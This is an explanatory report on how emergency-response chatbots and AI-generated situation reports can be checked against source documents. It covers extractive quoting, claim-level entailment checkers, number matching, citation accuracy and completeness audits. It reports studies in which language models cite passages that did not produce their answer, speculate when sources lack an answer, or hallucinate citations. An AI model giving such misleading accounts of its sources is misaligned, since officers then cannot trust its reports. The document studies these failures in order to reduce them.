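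Copied text can also leave out what the officer asked for. When a user asked who played a character's mother in the comedy *30 Rock*, the quoted answer began "she had a recurring role" and never named the actress, although her name was elsewhere in the source.

Lookup tables fail in a different way when a question is worded unexpectedly. "Casualties" can mean the dead alone or the dead and injured together, and "How bad is it in Westbeck?" doesn't match any row. The chatbot can ask what the officer means, which takes time, or let the model guess, which brings back some of the risk the table was meant to remove.

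Worledge and colleagues recommend extracts or quotations for high-stakes work where the information already exists in a presentable form, such as finding passages in legal documents. That description fits death tolls, road closures and shelter addresses well, but not a request to compare three towns and decide which needs boats first.

### Copied text that misleads

Copying guarantees the wording of an answer, but the software still has to choose the right passage. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested search models that compare vectors and found that they favoured short texts, texts with the relevant sentence near the start, and texts that repeated the name in the question. A deliberately hard test combined these weaknesses by pairing a passage that contained the answer with a short one that only repeated the name. The models chose the passage with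 the answer less than 10% of the time. Real posts rarely combine these weaknesses so fully, and a reranker may correct some bad choices. Still, it is plausible that someone would post "Harnley, poor Harnley, thinking of Harnley tonight" during a flood, which repeats the name but gives no useful information.

After finding a passage, an extractive system has to pick out the relevant words or decide that there are none. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) tested this step on 100 passages that their system had retrieved from research papers. Of these passages, 53 were irrelevant. About 65% of the words their best model selected were relevant, and it found 45% of the relevant words. It returned nothing for 60 passages. A version of Mistral, a general-purpose language model, returned nothing for only 35, so it must have extracted text from at least 18 irrelevant passages.

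One test question asked for the number of training examples left after a particular reduction of a dataset. A retrieved passage gave statistics about a dataset but didn't mention the reduction. The best model correctly returned nothing, while four others selected text anyway, including tables of dataset sizes. An officer who asks for the number of missing people could similarly be given the number of evacuees, copied word for word from a real source. The test was small, and research papers are harder to search than a short situation report, so the error rates may not apply to situation reports.

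A correct extract can also be out of date. In the 2023 CrisisFACTS assessment, 3,025 of 20,606 labels marked facts that an earlier day's summary had already covered. On the third day of the Beirut data, out-of-date facts outnumbered useful ones by 154 to 94. These labels cover entries that systems wrote as well as those they copied. But an extractive system can't reword an old post to make its age clear, so it has to display the date. In the task from *CrisisLTLSum* (2022), another collection of crisis timelines, a post is added only if it contributes something new to all the earlier ones, which limits repetition.

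Copied text can also lose its context. For *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had made by copying from news articles, and 30% contained a misleading or confusing passage. The most common fault, in 15% of summaries, was a word such as "he" or "that" with nothing clear to refer to. One article reported that more than 200 climbers had died attempting Mount Everest and, separately, that an expedition would clear rubbish from the mountain. A system that copied fragments of sentences produced "More than 200 climbers have died to clean up the trash". Copying whole sentences would have prevented that error, but the Torino framework joins up to seven texts by different people into one item, which makes similar errors more likely.

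Errors can also enter a figure table when it is filled. A language model filling it might file Westbeck's 85 homes under Harnley, and every later lookup would repeat the mistake with a time and an issuer attached. Software can check that each value appears in its source sentence, which catches altered digits but not a wrong place. A matching number alone proves little. In Kumar's audit, 25 official figures also appeared in the day's social media posts, but only 4 of them referred to the same thing in both.

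### Whether these errors are easier to see

Supporters of copying can reply that it leaves the reader less to check. The reader of a quotation has to check only whether it fits the request and whether the surrounding text changes its meaning, while the reader of a rewritten sentence must also compare its wording with the source. Worledge and colleagues found that paraphrasing quoted answers increased checking time by more than 40%. In quoted answers, 3 of 1,383 citations failed to support their text, compared with 23 of 998 in condensed answers. All three failed because the quotation had lost its context.

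These results support the reply for errors that appear on the screen. An officer who asks about Harnley and receives a sentence about Westbeck can see the mismatch. But "They counted 85 flooded homes" looks like a complete answer unless the software also shows the sentences around it, and a misfiled row looks like any other unless the table stores the sentence it came from. Adding both takes little work when the source is a 3,000-word report. Neither helps when the search misses a passage, because the officer has nothing on the screen to question.

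## The case for checking every generated claim against the report

Copying keeps a model from rewording the evidence, but it often leaves the officer to work out the conclusion. Some developers would rather let the chatbot write the conclusion and have software trace every claim to the report before anyone reads it. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a checker that their company sells and argue that a safeguard doesn't scale if it depends on a tired person remembering to check.

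### Splitting an answer and testing each claim

Suppose a short generated report on the Harnley flood has three sentences:

1. By 18:00 on Tuesday, the county coroner had confirmed 12 deaths in Harnley.
2. At the same hour, the town council counted 340 flooded homes in Harnley.
3. On Monday morning, fire crews counted 85 flooded homes in the part of Westbeck east of the bridge.

An officer asks for the latest figures, and the chatbot writes:

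> Twelve people had died in Harnley by 18:00 on Tuesday (sentence 1). By then the flood had reached 340 homes in Harnley (sentence 2) and 85 in Westbeck (sentence 3). Twenty people are missing (sentence 1).

Before displaying this answer, the software takes five steps:

1. It splits the answer into single claims. There are four here, because the second sentence makes two. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "85 in Westbeck" becomes "The flood had reached 85 homes in Westbeck by 18:00 on Tuesday."
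2. It finds the passage that the answer cites for each claim. If there is no citation, it searches the report for the closest passage.
3. It tests whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim.
4. It compares every number in the claim with the passage, along with the number's unit, place, category and date.
5. It shows the claim if it passes, corrects it if the report has the right version, and withholds it if the report has nothing to support it.

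| Claim | Entailed? | Number and unit | Place | Category | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 people dead in Harnley by Tuesday 18:00 | Yes | Match | Match | Match | Match | Show |
| 340 homes flooded in Harnley by Tuesday 18:00 | Yes | Match | Match | Match | Match | Show |
| 85 homes flooded in Westbeck by Tuesday 18:00 | No | Match | Report covers only the part east of the bridge | Match | Report gives Monday morning | Correct |
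| 20 people missing | No | Not in report | – | Not in report | – | Withhold |

The officer would see the first two claims unchanged, the figure of 85 with its correct place and date, and a note that the report gives no number of missing people. The figure of 340 homes passes every check because it matches the report, even though the flood actually reached 430 homes.

The procedure also checks only the claims in the answer. If the chatbot had left out the deaths, the other claims would still have passed. A correct statement about Westbeck would pass even if the officer had asked about Harnley, unless the software also compares the answer with the question.

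### Where the steps can fail

Splitting an answer into separate claims can remove the context a number needs. *MARCH* (2026) tells a model to write a question for each important number in an answer, worded so that only that number can be correct. Its example of a bad question asks how many people will take the bar exam in 2025 but omits that the original statement was about Beijing. For Westbeck, a good question would be "How many homes in Westbeck had the flood reached by 18:00 on Tuesday?" A second model could try to answer it from the report without seeing the chatbot's figure of 85, and the correct reply would be that the report gives no such figure.

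Developers often allow three verdicts in the entailment test. The prompt in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) offers "Support", "Contradict" and "Not Enough Evidence". The model must use only the supplied evidence and look closely at numbers, units, conditions and qualifiers such as "approximately". Separating contradiction from missing evidence is useful in an emergency because the software can correct a contradicted claim from the report, but an unsupported one needs another source.

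Some claims are easier to check than others. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) contrasts a contract's liability cap of $5,000,000, which software can compare directly with the source, with a clause whose exceptions, scope and dates must all be preserved. Software could likewise compare "The shelter has 200 beds" directly with the disaster report. "Crews may enter the plant after 20:00 unless the gas reading rises, except through the east gate" is more like the clause, and an answer that left out the gas reading or the east gate could get someone hurt.

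Comparing numbers requires rules about which differences to accept. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) sets out four kinds of match:

- the values are identical;
- they are equal after rounding to a set number of decimal places;
- they are the same value in different notation, such as 12,000 and 12 thousand;
- they differ by less than a set tolerance, and the answer includes a word such as "about".

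Under this protocol, any number that the model hasn't linked to a stored claim counts as unverified. A developer might reasonably accept an approximate figure for flooded homes but require an exact match for deaths.

Some correct answers contain a number that isn't in the report. If the toll was 9 in the morning and 12 in the evening, the increase is 3, but an entailment model may find no sentence to support it. *FinGround* (2026), a checker for financial answers, works out which formula the answer implies, fetches the inputs from tables and repeats the calculation, with a tolerance of 0.5%. Its F1 score on such figures, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 90.2%. But a check of the arithmetic alone would also pass the misleading total of 425 flooded homes for Harnley and Westbeck, so the software also has to compare the dates and areas of the inputs.

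The correction step can introduce new errors. When AI research tools revised their own reports in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's tool lost an average of 7.0 supported claims and 11.2 citations, and 68% of the reports that another tool, Sonar, revised after self-reflection had no citations. Those reports are much longer than a chatbot's answer, but it would still be sensible to check a corrected answer again. Copying a sentence from the disaster report is less risky than having a model rewrite the answer.

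### Entailment models and model judges

An entailment model scores how well a passage supports a claim. Developers set a threshold, and the software flags any claim that scores below it. Vectara, an AI company, makes one such model called HHEM, short for Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model. The open version has only 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, so running it on every claim takes little computing power. MiniCheck is another family of small checkers. Its developers trained it on examples they generated with GPT-4, because examples labelled by people were scarce.

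A general-purpose language model can do the same job when given written instructions. Researchers call a model used this way a model judge. It needs no special training, but it is usually slower and more expensive.

Researchers usually compare checkers by balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines in a form equivalent to:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of unsupported statements caught + share of supported statements passed)

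Ordinary accuracy can be a misleading measure of a checker. If 97% of a chatbot's answers are faithful, a checker that passes every answer is right 97% of the time but misses every unfaithful one. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a deliberately hard test of automatic checkers. It uses summaries that ten language models wrote of the same passages, and keeps the groups in which the checkers disagreed most often. Eleven people, most of them specialists, labelled 660 of these summaries. None of the checkers did much better than random guessing, which would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. GPT-4-Turbo did best at 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 56.3%, the best version of MiniCheck 55.0% and the open version of HHEM 51.4%.

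The specialists also found the task hard. When they worked separately, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, it reached 0.748 for clear cases, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So some of the checkers' apparent errors must come from disputed labels.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) repeated the test without the ambiguous cases and added three other collections. They ran each checker on whole summaries and, separately, on the individual claims that a language model had extracted from them.

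| Balanced accuracy | FaithBench, whole summaries | FaithBench, single claims | Average of four collections, whole summaries | Average of four collections, single claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.6% | 66.7% | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 55.7% | 60.1% | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 65.9% | 65.3% | 76.6% | 73.0% |
| o3-mini as judge | 68.8% | 67.4% | 75.0% | 72.1% |

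Splitting summaries into claims helped HHEM a great deal on FaithBench but slightly lowered the averages for the larger checkers. The two judges had different instructions for whole summaries and for claims, so splitting may not have caused their lower scores. HHEM was at a disadvantage on FaithBench because the researchers had used it to help choose the hard cases.

Hobbs and Hinson show the advantage of splitting more clearly. On a set of news articles with summaries of several sentences, their checker correctly judged 15 claims that one of its component models had got wrong when working alone. In eight of these cases, reading one sentence at a time exposed a single wrong detail in an otherwise correct summary, much like a chatbot's answer with three correct figures and one wrong one.

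### FaithJudge and its need for labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues also developed FaithJudge, which gives a model judge several other summaries of the same text in which people have already marked the unsupported parts. On FaithBench, the judge received nine labelled summaries of an article and then assessed the tenth. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%. The judge caught 322 of 396 clearly bad summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones (13%).

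An operations centre can't use FaithJudge straight away on a situation report written an hour ago, because nobody has labelled any answers about it. Staff could create labelled examples by asking the chatbot test questions while a supervisor reviews the report. FaithJudge caught more errors as the number of labelled examples grew, so even a few might help. But the supervisor would have to find the errors first, and repeat the work for each new report.

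### Newer results

A larger and more recent comparison uses LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 collections of human-labelled claims and source documents. On its 29,320 test claims, Hobbs and Hinson's checker had an average balanced accuracy of 79.5%, the same as the best single model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scored 77.2%, according to *HalluGuard*. Progress on this benchmark has been slow, although some of the remaining errors may again be due to disputed labels.

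GauntletScore checks each claim with two fast commercial models. It adds a third, slower model unless both return a confident verdict that the document supports the claim. It counts a contradiction only when two models find one. On average it passed 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. The fast models alone passed about 89% and caught about 66%. Developers can therefore trade missed errors against false alarms, but they have not found a setting that avoids both.

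The two fast models confidently agreed that a claim was supported in 20% of cases, and they were right in 98.7% of those. A report chatbot could show such claims immediately and run the slower check on the rest.

Its accuracy varied by collection, from 60% on answers to experts' questions to 91% on statements in chains of reasoning. Accuracy also tended to fall as source documents got longer, from 81.0% for those under 200 words to 77.4% for those of 800 words or more. A typical situation report of 3,000 words is much longer than the passages in FaithBench, most of which have fewer than 400.

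Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, give a possible reason for the difficulty with long texts. They tested five checkers on 11 datasets and found them biased against statements that were heavily reworded or drew on distant parts of a document. An officer's question may need a toll from the first page and a qualification from the last, and these checkers tend to misjudge correct answers that combine such details. The checkers also disagreed with one another, so Godbole and Jia advise testing a checker by hand on the intended material before relying on it.

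### Checking the numbers

General scores are weak evidence of how well a model checks casualty figures, because many of the test claims contain no numbers. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) altered the figures in claims from real fact-checks. In one example, a model without special training accepted an altered claim that US unemployment was "six percent", although the evidence gave it as 3.5%.

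GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, rejected 74% of the claims that the researchers had made false. That average includes figures hidden behind "#" symbols and percentages turned negative, which the model usually missed but which are unlikely in a casualty report. It did better on the kinds of wrong numbers an officer might see, but still missed 14% of those written in words and 10% of random replacements. It also accepted only 78% of the unaltered true claims. The evidence in these fact-checks is often harder to interpret than a sentence in a situation report, so false alarms might be rarer in situation reports.

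Training on altered claims made a large difference. Aarnes and Setty trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on a mixture of original and altered claims, and it rejected 97.7% of the false claims while still accepting 93% of the original true ones. When they trained it only on original claims, it accepted 96% of the true ones but rejected under 13% of every type of altered claim. A developer who trained a checker only on original claims could therefore get excellent results on similar claims and fail to notice that the checker rarely catches wrong numbers.

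A checker can wrongly reject a correct figure because it is written in a different form. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) counts a true claim as still true when "25 percent" becomes "between 20 and 30 percent". Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of the original true claims but only 44% after such changes. GPT-5's results hardly changed, so developers can reduce the problem by choosing the checking model carefully.

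Plain number matching needs no language model. Software extracts the digits from the answer and looks for them in the report. This catches a 340 that has become 430, unless 430 appears elsewhere in the report. But it would miss the error of attributing the 85 homes to all of Westbeck, because the number 85 is in the report.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), pattern matching caught 45% of the wrong counts in the output of AI agents. Comparing the output with stored records of what the agents' tools had returned caught 87.6%. Like the rows of a figure table, these records show what each number counts, so developers who have already built such a table for lookups could also use it for checking.

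Number matching can also reject more supported claims than unsupported ones. A number-comparison rule in *GauntletScore* rejected 107 supported claims while catching 29 unsupported ones. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), an automatic detector missed 1 of 88 fabricated figures but raised false alarms on 7 of 54 sound outputs. Six of those seven outputs gave the right amount in another format, such as "$X million". Converting every number to a standard form before comparing it should remove most false alarms of this kind.

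### Why a citation is not proof

A numbered reference after a claim shows only that the model produced a reference, although it looks like evidence that someone or something has checked the claim.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) measures citation accuracy and citation thoroughness. Accuracy is the share of an answer's citations whose source supports the statement. Thoroughness is the share of all possible supporting citations that the answer includes. In the paper's worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so accuracy is 57%. Ten supporting citations were possible and the answer includes four of them, so thoroughness is 40%. Poor accuracy is the greater danger for an officer, because one good citation per claim is usually enough.

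Recent research tools are more accurate than this example, but errors are still common. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark where accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. On another benchmark, with stricter tasks drawn from real use, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Citing one short report should be easier than citing pages from the open web, as these tools do.

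A citation can also support a claim without being the source of the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite any document that mentions Berlin. The answer is right either way, but the citation is correct only if the document says that Berlin is the capital. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized.

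Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control. They had a model answer a question from five passages and cite one for each sentence. Then they copied four consecutive words from the answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

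About 14% and 15% of the citations moved to the altered passage on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 9% on a third set and 2.9% on questions with web passages. Without the added words, the model had cited none of these passages for those claims. Wallat and colleagues did not subtract the citations that would have occurred anyway, so their rates are not directly comparable with these. Khan and Bhuyan used models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and larger models may behave differently. Three of the models had extra training that rewarded correct answers, but they were no better at citing.

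An entailment test on the cited passage would catch the move to the Batman episode, because the rest of that passage has nothing to do with the film. In a report chatbot, the same test would miss an answer that came from training and happened to agree with the report. This matters less for the officer, since the report does support the answer, than for tests on famous past disasters, where the model may remember the toll.

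### What the officer sees after checking

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 30 depart from the report. Suppose also that a checker catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, rates close to FaithJudge's on FaithBench.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Flagged | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The checker reduces the share of wrong answers on the screen from 3% to about 0.7%. But 97 of the 121 alarms, or 80%, are false. Right answers far outnumber wrong ones, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the right ones produces most of the alarms.

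As the chatbot improves, a larger share of the checker's alarms are false. If 100 answers in 1,000 were wrong, the same checker would catch 80 of them and flag 90 correct ones, so slightly more than half of its alarms would be false. If only 10 were wrong, it would catch 8 and flag 99 correct ones, and 93% of its alarms would be false.

GauntletScore's average rates on LLM-AggreFact give a less favourable result than the assumed rates. If 30 of 1,000 answers were wrong, a checker with those average rates would catch about 23 of them and wrongly flag about 176 correct answers. Seven of the 801 answers shown would still be wrong, and 88% of the flags would be false.

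These calculations treat each answer as a single statement. If an answer makes four supported claims and the checker wrongly flags each with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34

About a third of the completely correct answers would then trigger an alarm, so the software should withhold individual claims and let the rest of the answer through.

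The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does with the flagged claim. If it hides the claim, the officer usually loses a correct figure. If it shows the claim with a warning, the officer has to investigate, and Hobbs and Hinson warn that people learn to ignore a checker that often raises false alarms. For a short report, it is better to replace the flagged claim with the report's own sentence. The answer then takes a little longer to read, but a false alarm does little harm.

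The assumed 80% also does not show which errors get through. A judge built on the same model as the chatbot may misread the same sentence in the same way, so the errors that remain could also be the hardest for a person to spot. Using a different kind of test, such as number matching alongside an entailment model, gives some protection. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) supports mixing methods. It altered more and more of the facts in a set of answers and found that scores from model judges generally followed the changes less closely than scores from other techniques.

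### Evidence tags in DisasterAgent

*DisasterAgent* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) checks claims when the report is written, before any chatbot answers from it. The system describes damage using two satellite or aerial images, one taken before a disaster and one after. Specialised image programs mark buildings, roads, water and other features in each image, and the system records how each area changed.

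A language model that can also process images then turns this record into single claims, such as that a river has expanded over farmland. Each claim includes references to the areas that support it. In a separate step, the model receives only the two images and one claim, and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. The system keeps claims that score at least 0.7 and numbers them, and the model cites those numbers when it writes the report.

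A reader can follow a claim's tag back to the marked areas of the images. In one flood report, a tagged claim is that a body of water had grown to about 2.2 times its earlier size. The marked area covers 79,039 pixels before the flood and 173,648 after, a ratio of 2.197. The reader can check both the arithmetic and the outlines on the images.

Another AI model scored the factual correctness of the damage descriptions from 0 to 5. DisasterAgent averaged 2.88, against 1.81 for the underlying language model alone and 2.34 for EarthAgent, an earlier system with the same image programs. When Li and colleagues removed the checked claims from DisasterAgent, its score fell to 2.56. The checked claims therefore seem to improve accuracy, though 2.88 is still well below the maximum score.

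The tags did not improve the building counts. DisasterAgent's counts of damaged buildings were wrong by 19.00 on average, and EarthAgent's by 18.82. Both systems take their counts from the same image programs, and tagging a count with its source doesn't correct the programs' errors.

On the main test set, 94.86% of the reports contained at least one evidence tag, with an average of 3.4 tags per report. These figures don't measure how often the cited evidence supports the sentence. The same language model writes the claims, scores them and writes the report, so the confidence score isn't an independent assessment.

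### Provenance mistakes in SRCoT

The method in *Self-Reflective Chain-of-Thought (SRCoT)* (Broszio, Hoffmann and Paschke, 2026) checks a draft and then revises it. It keeps local conditions, general knowledge, past experience and the current incident in separate stores, and labels each retrieved passage with the store it came from. The tests used invented ambulance cases and a simulation of emergency operations in Munich.

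The system retrieves passages by shared words, writes a draft and lists what is missing. It then searches for the missing information and revises the draft. An optional judge splits the result into claims, looks for evidence for each one and records the links. A control program can then accept the text, search further, revise again, ask a person or abstain. If a value isn't in the sources, the system has to write "not specified".

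This rule worked in some of the published examples. One inventory entry for absorbent material broke off after "10 ...", and the system reported the quantity as not specified instead of completing the entry. In a stroke case, it asked for the patient's blood glucose and the time symptoms began, which were missing.

In one test, the researchers added control-room messages that escalated a simulated house fire into an incident with many casualties, and the incident record became very large. The system still produced an organised report, but some passages attributed statements to the wrong source. In another test, a patient felt nauseous and the record didn't mention any reason to avoid the usual drug. With early versions of the prompt, the model could take this to mean that no such reason existed.

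Broszio and colleagues presented selected examples and did not compare SRCoT with a simpler system, so the study doesn't show whether the checks reduce errors overall. They warn that the judge can fabricate evidence or score it wrongly. The system ran on a laptop without an internet connection, which would be useful when a disaster cuts communications, but requests took minutes. That may be acceptable for writing a report but is too slow for many questions during an emergency response.

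The system was particularly weak on totals. It sometimes took the amount of fuel used from an overview and missed further entries in the logs of individual incidents. A claim check would pass such a total because the overview supports it. Broszio and colleagues are adding a program that looks for different values of the same quantity and triggers a revision when it finds them. A report chatbot needs a similar test, since a report that gives 9 deaths on one page and 12 on another will support either answer.

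## The case for treating a generated report as an unverified lead

A chatbot that follows its report perfectly will repeat every error and omission in it, and software that checks the answers against the same report will not catch them. Kumar therefore advises staff to treat a report generated from social media as an unverified signal and to get its figures again from official channels. Agencies should not issue such a report under their own names.

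### Completeness

Kumar compared 121 professional reports with 261 generated ones. They covered Hurricane Irma, Hurricane Maria and the Puebla earthquake in Mexico, all in 2017, the 2018 floods in Kerala, India, and Cyclone Idai in 2019. The professional reports came from ReliefWeb. Two DeepSeek models wrote the others from HumAID, the archive of tweets that Belcastro and colleagues also used. For each day with at least 30 tweets, a model read up to 400 of them and wrote a report. Some prompts contained only a request for a situation report, while others listed the information that professional reports contain.

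That list has 15 items, including casualties, damage, displacement, access, funding, and the report's own date and issuer. To draw it up, Kumar had a model label the kinds of information in 56 professional reports on Idai, grouped similar labels by computer, and then reviewed and merged the most common groups. A model judge marked each item in each report as present (1), partial (0.5) or absent (0). Completeness is the average:

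completeness = sum of item scores / number of items scored

A report with ten items present, three partial and two absent would score 11.5 / 15, or 0.77.

On Idai, with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the best combination of model and prompt averaged 0.827 and the professional reports averaged 0.821. This difference is not statistically significant (95% interval −0.049 to 0.059), and it didn't replicate when three other models judged the same reports. All three scored the professional reports above every generated set. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, gave the professional reports 0.845 and the best generated set 0.819.

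The method may have favoured either side. The list came from the same 56 professional reports, which probably raised their scores. But the judges saw only the first 20,000 characters of each report, and many professional reports are longer. When Kumar had 12 of the longer reports judged in full, their average score rose by 0.056, about nine times the difference between 0.827 and 0.821.

Even a rough tie is a warning for anyone who reviews these reports. A supervisor who skims the headings of a generated report will find most of the expected topics, but the score doesn't test whether the figures under those headings are right.

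### Missing figures

Kumar checked the figures with a program instead of a model judge. The program extracted the numbers from each generated report, from professional reports published the same day and from all of that day's posts, then looked for exact matches. The main results exclude Puebla and Kerala, which had only eight same-day pairs of reports each.

| | Idai | Irma | Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
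| Official figures that the generated reports reproduced | 11.0% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Official casualty figures that they reproduced | 33.0% | 52.1% | 12.5% |
| Generated figures that also appeared in official reports | 14.9% | 16.3% | 15.3% |
| Generated figures that also appeared in the day's posts | 85.4% | 90.1% | 85.8% |
| Official figures that also appeared in the day's posts, before the audit | 14.3% | 14.3% | 19.6% |

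The generated reports did better on deaths, injuries and missing people than on other figures, perhaps because death tolls circulate widely. For Hurricane Irma, they included 52.1% of the official casualty figures, though this result comes from only eight pairs of reports. A chatbot answering from the generated reports would still lack nearly half of those figures.

The models mostly repeated figures from the posts, and most of the official figures were not in the posts, so fabrication doesn't explain most of the gap between generated and official figures. Kumar examined 25 of the matches between generated figures and posts by hand, and in 24 of them both numbers referred to the same thing.

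The table's last row needs correcting for coincidence. Kumar also examined 25 matches between official figures and posts, and 21 were accidental, because common numbers turn up somewhere in any large collection of posts. For instance, an official count of 12 damaged clinics would match a post about 12 stranded families. The program also missed 5 figures that were in the posts, out of 50 official figures it reported as absent.

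Applying both error rates to Idai gives a rough estimate of the share of official figures that the posts really contained:

0.143 × 4/25 + 0.857 × 5/50 ≈ 0.11

That is about one in nine. The samples are small, so the true share could be half or double that. Either way, a better model could not have recovered most of the official figures from these posts. The audit didn't cover the matches between generated and official reports, so coincidences may also have inflated the first three rows.

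A figure may be true even if no official figure matches it. A post about six families on a roof could be accurate but too local for a national report. It is useful as a lead because it tells a crew where to look.

### Dates and issuers

The generated reports also gave less information about their own origin, such as the report date and issuer. For each disaster and judge, Kumar compared the professional reports' score for these details with the best generated set's score. Two judges scored all five disasters and two more scored Idai. The professional reports scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by 0.200 to 0.458 on a scale from 0 to 1.

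Other gaps depended on the disaster. With Luna as the judge, the professional reports led by 0.288 on displaced people after Idai but trailed by 0.035 after Irma. A study of Idai alone would have suggested that posts are always a poor source on displacement.

Generated reports differ from official ones more consistently in provenance, because they draw on posts, which are not official publications. OCHA's *Situation Report (Sitrep)* lists aid organisations, donors, government agencies and clusters (groups of agencies working on one kind of need) among the sources for its reports. An officer who doubts one of those figures can call the office that supplied it. A developer could easily add the time of generation and the times of the posts to a generated report, but those times don't show when somebody made a count. Software also can't give a figure a coroner's authority if no coroner issued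 it.

### Using the report as a lead

Suppose people post that 340 homes have flooded in Harnley, and the town council hasn't published a count. A chatbot that treats its report as a set of leads would answer: "Posts from Tuesday afternoon mention 340 flooded homes. This report has no official count. The town council may have one." The officer still gets the number, along with a reason to call the council.

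Kumar advises reviewers to check a draft's figures, dates and sources rather than its headings. They should also look for personal data, because some generated reports repeated phone numbers and email addresses from the posts. Organisations choosing a tool can run it on past emergencies and compare its figures with official reports from the same day.

Current competitions don't necessarily reward complete reports. LT4CPR (2026), a workshop on language technology for crises, invited teams to generate structured situation reports from social media messages. According to Kumar, the official ranking averages two automatic measures, BERTScore and BLEURT. Reports with higher BERTScores tended to be less complete in Kumar's data, so a high rank is weak evidence that a tool includes the figures responders need.

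The study has several limits:

- Both models that wrote reports came from DeepSeek, so other models might select or present the figures differently.
- HumAID is a small sample from about 24 million tweets and contains only English-language ones. Idai did much of its damage in Mozambique, where the official language is Portuguese, so figures posted in Portuguese were outside the test.
- One of the DeepSeek models also proposed the categories behind the 15 items. The only person who checked the judges' scores was Kumar, who had approved the list. Gemini agreed with Kumar on 91 of 100 items. These problems affect completeness and the gap in provenance, but not the figure matching, which used neither the list nor a judge.
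- No emergency staff used the reports, and Kumar didn't measure whether the drafts would have arrived before the official ones.

The lack of a timing test matters most for the argument that staff should question generated reports directly. A draft available at nine in the morning with a tenth of the official figures could still be useful if the official report comes out at six in the evening, though the officer would have to treat the draft as provisional.

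### Would better sources make better reports?

Supporters of generated reports can reply that Kumar's results count against tweets as a source of official figures, not against generated reports in general. Kumar partly agrees and suggests that drafting would probably work better with access to the channels that official figures come from, but the study didn't test this.

The 2025 framework from Decostanzi and colleagues is an example of what such a system could look like. It produces a report of questions and cited answers. Its documents came from a collection covering 142 online sources, with about 40% of the material from ReliefWeb. For each crisis, the researchers used between 47 and 143 documents about one country, all from a single week.

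The software generates questions, discards any that are political, about the distant past or future, or about the wrong country, and then answers the rest. The report opens with a summary, and readers can view the rest as questions and answers or as short summaries, arranged by subject or by the United Nations' development goals. One report cost less than two dollars to generate.

Three humanitarian experts judged 84.7% of a sample of the questions relevant and 76.4% urgent. Five experts then compared the framework's reports with those from two other systems. They rated the framework highly for depth and for combining sources. The paper gives overall rankings from four of the five, and three of those four put the framework first. None of the three systems did particularly well on reliability.

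The errors help explain that caution. When the sources lacked an answer, the model's response sometimes acknowledged this but still included speculation. A question about the specific warnings aviation authorities had received about an Indonesian volcano produced only the answer that the volcanology agency had issued a warning. The researchers also classed 3.0% of the 1,146 citations they checked as hallucinations, which is about 34 citations across 130 answers, or roughly one for every four answers.

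Better sources supply much of what posts lack. A ReliefWeb document usually has an issuer and a date that the model can copy, and it is more likely to contain the official count. But Decostanzi and colleagues tested whether citations supported the claims, not whether the figures matched official counts, so their results can't show how much of Kumar's gap better sources would close.

They also acknowledge that gaps and inconsistencies in the documents carry through to the questions and answers. Their system reads only running text and ignores tables and images, where many counts appear. Kumar evaluated 14 professional products on the Puebla earthquake, and 10 of them were infographics or snapshots. Documents from a single week can give several death tolls for the same event, each correct on the day it was issued. Official sources can also be unreliable. GANNET's reviewers found government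 propaganda among its sources on Myanmar.

Timing is the harder problem. Even these well-documented crises averaged only about 7 to 20 documents a day. In the first hours of a flood there may be none, so a report may have only posts to draw on.

### Grading posts before writing the report

For those hours, Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026), in *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, propose grading each post first. They criticise systems such as the one from Belcastro and colleagues for treating every classified post as equally plausible.

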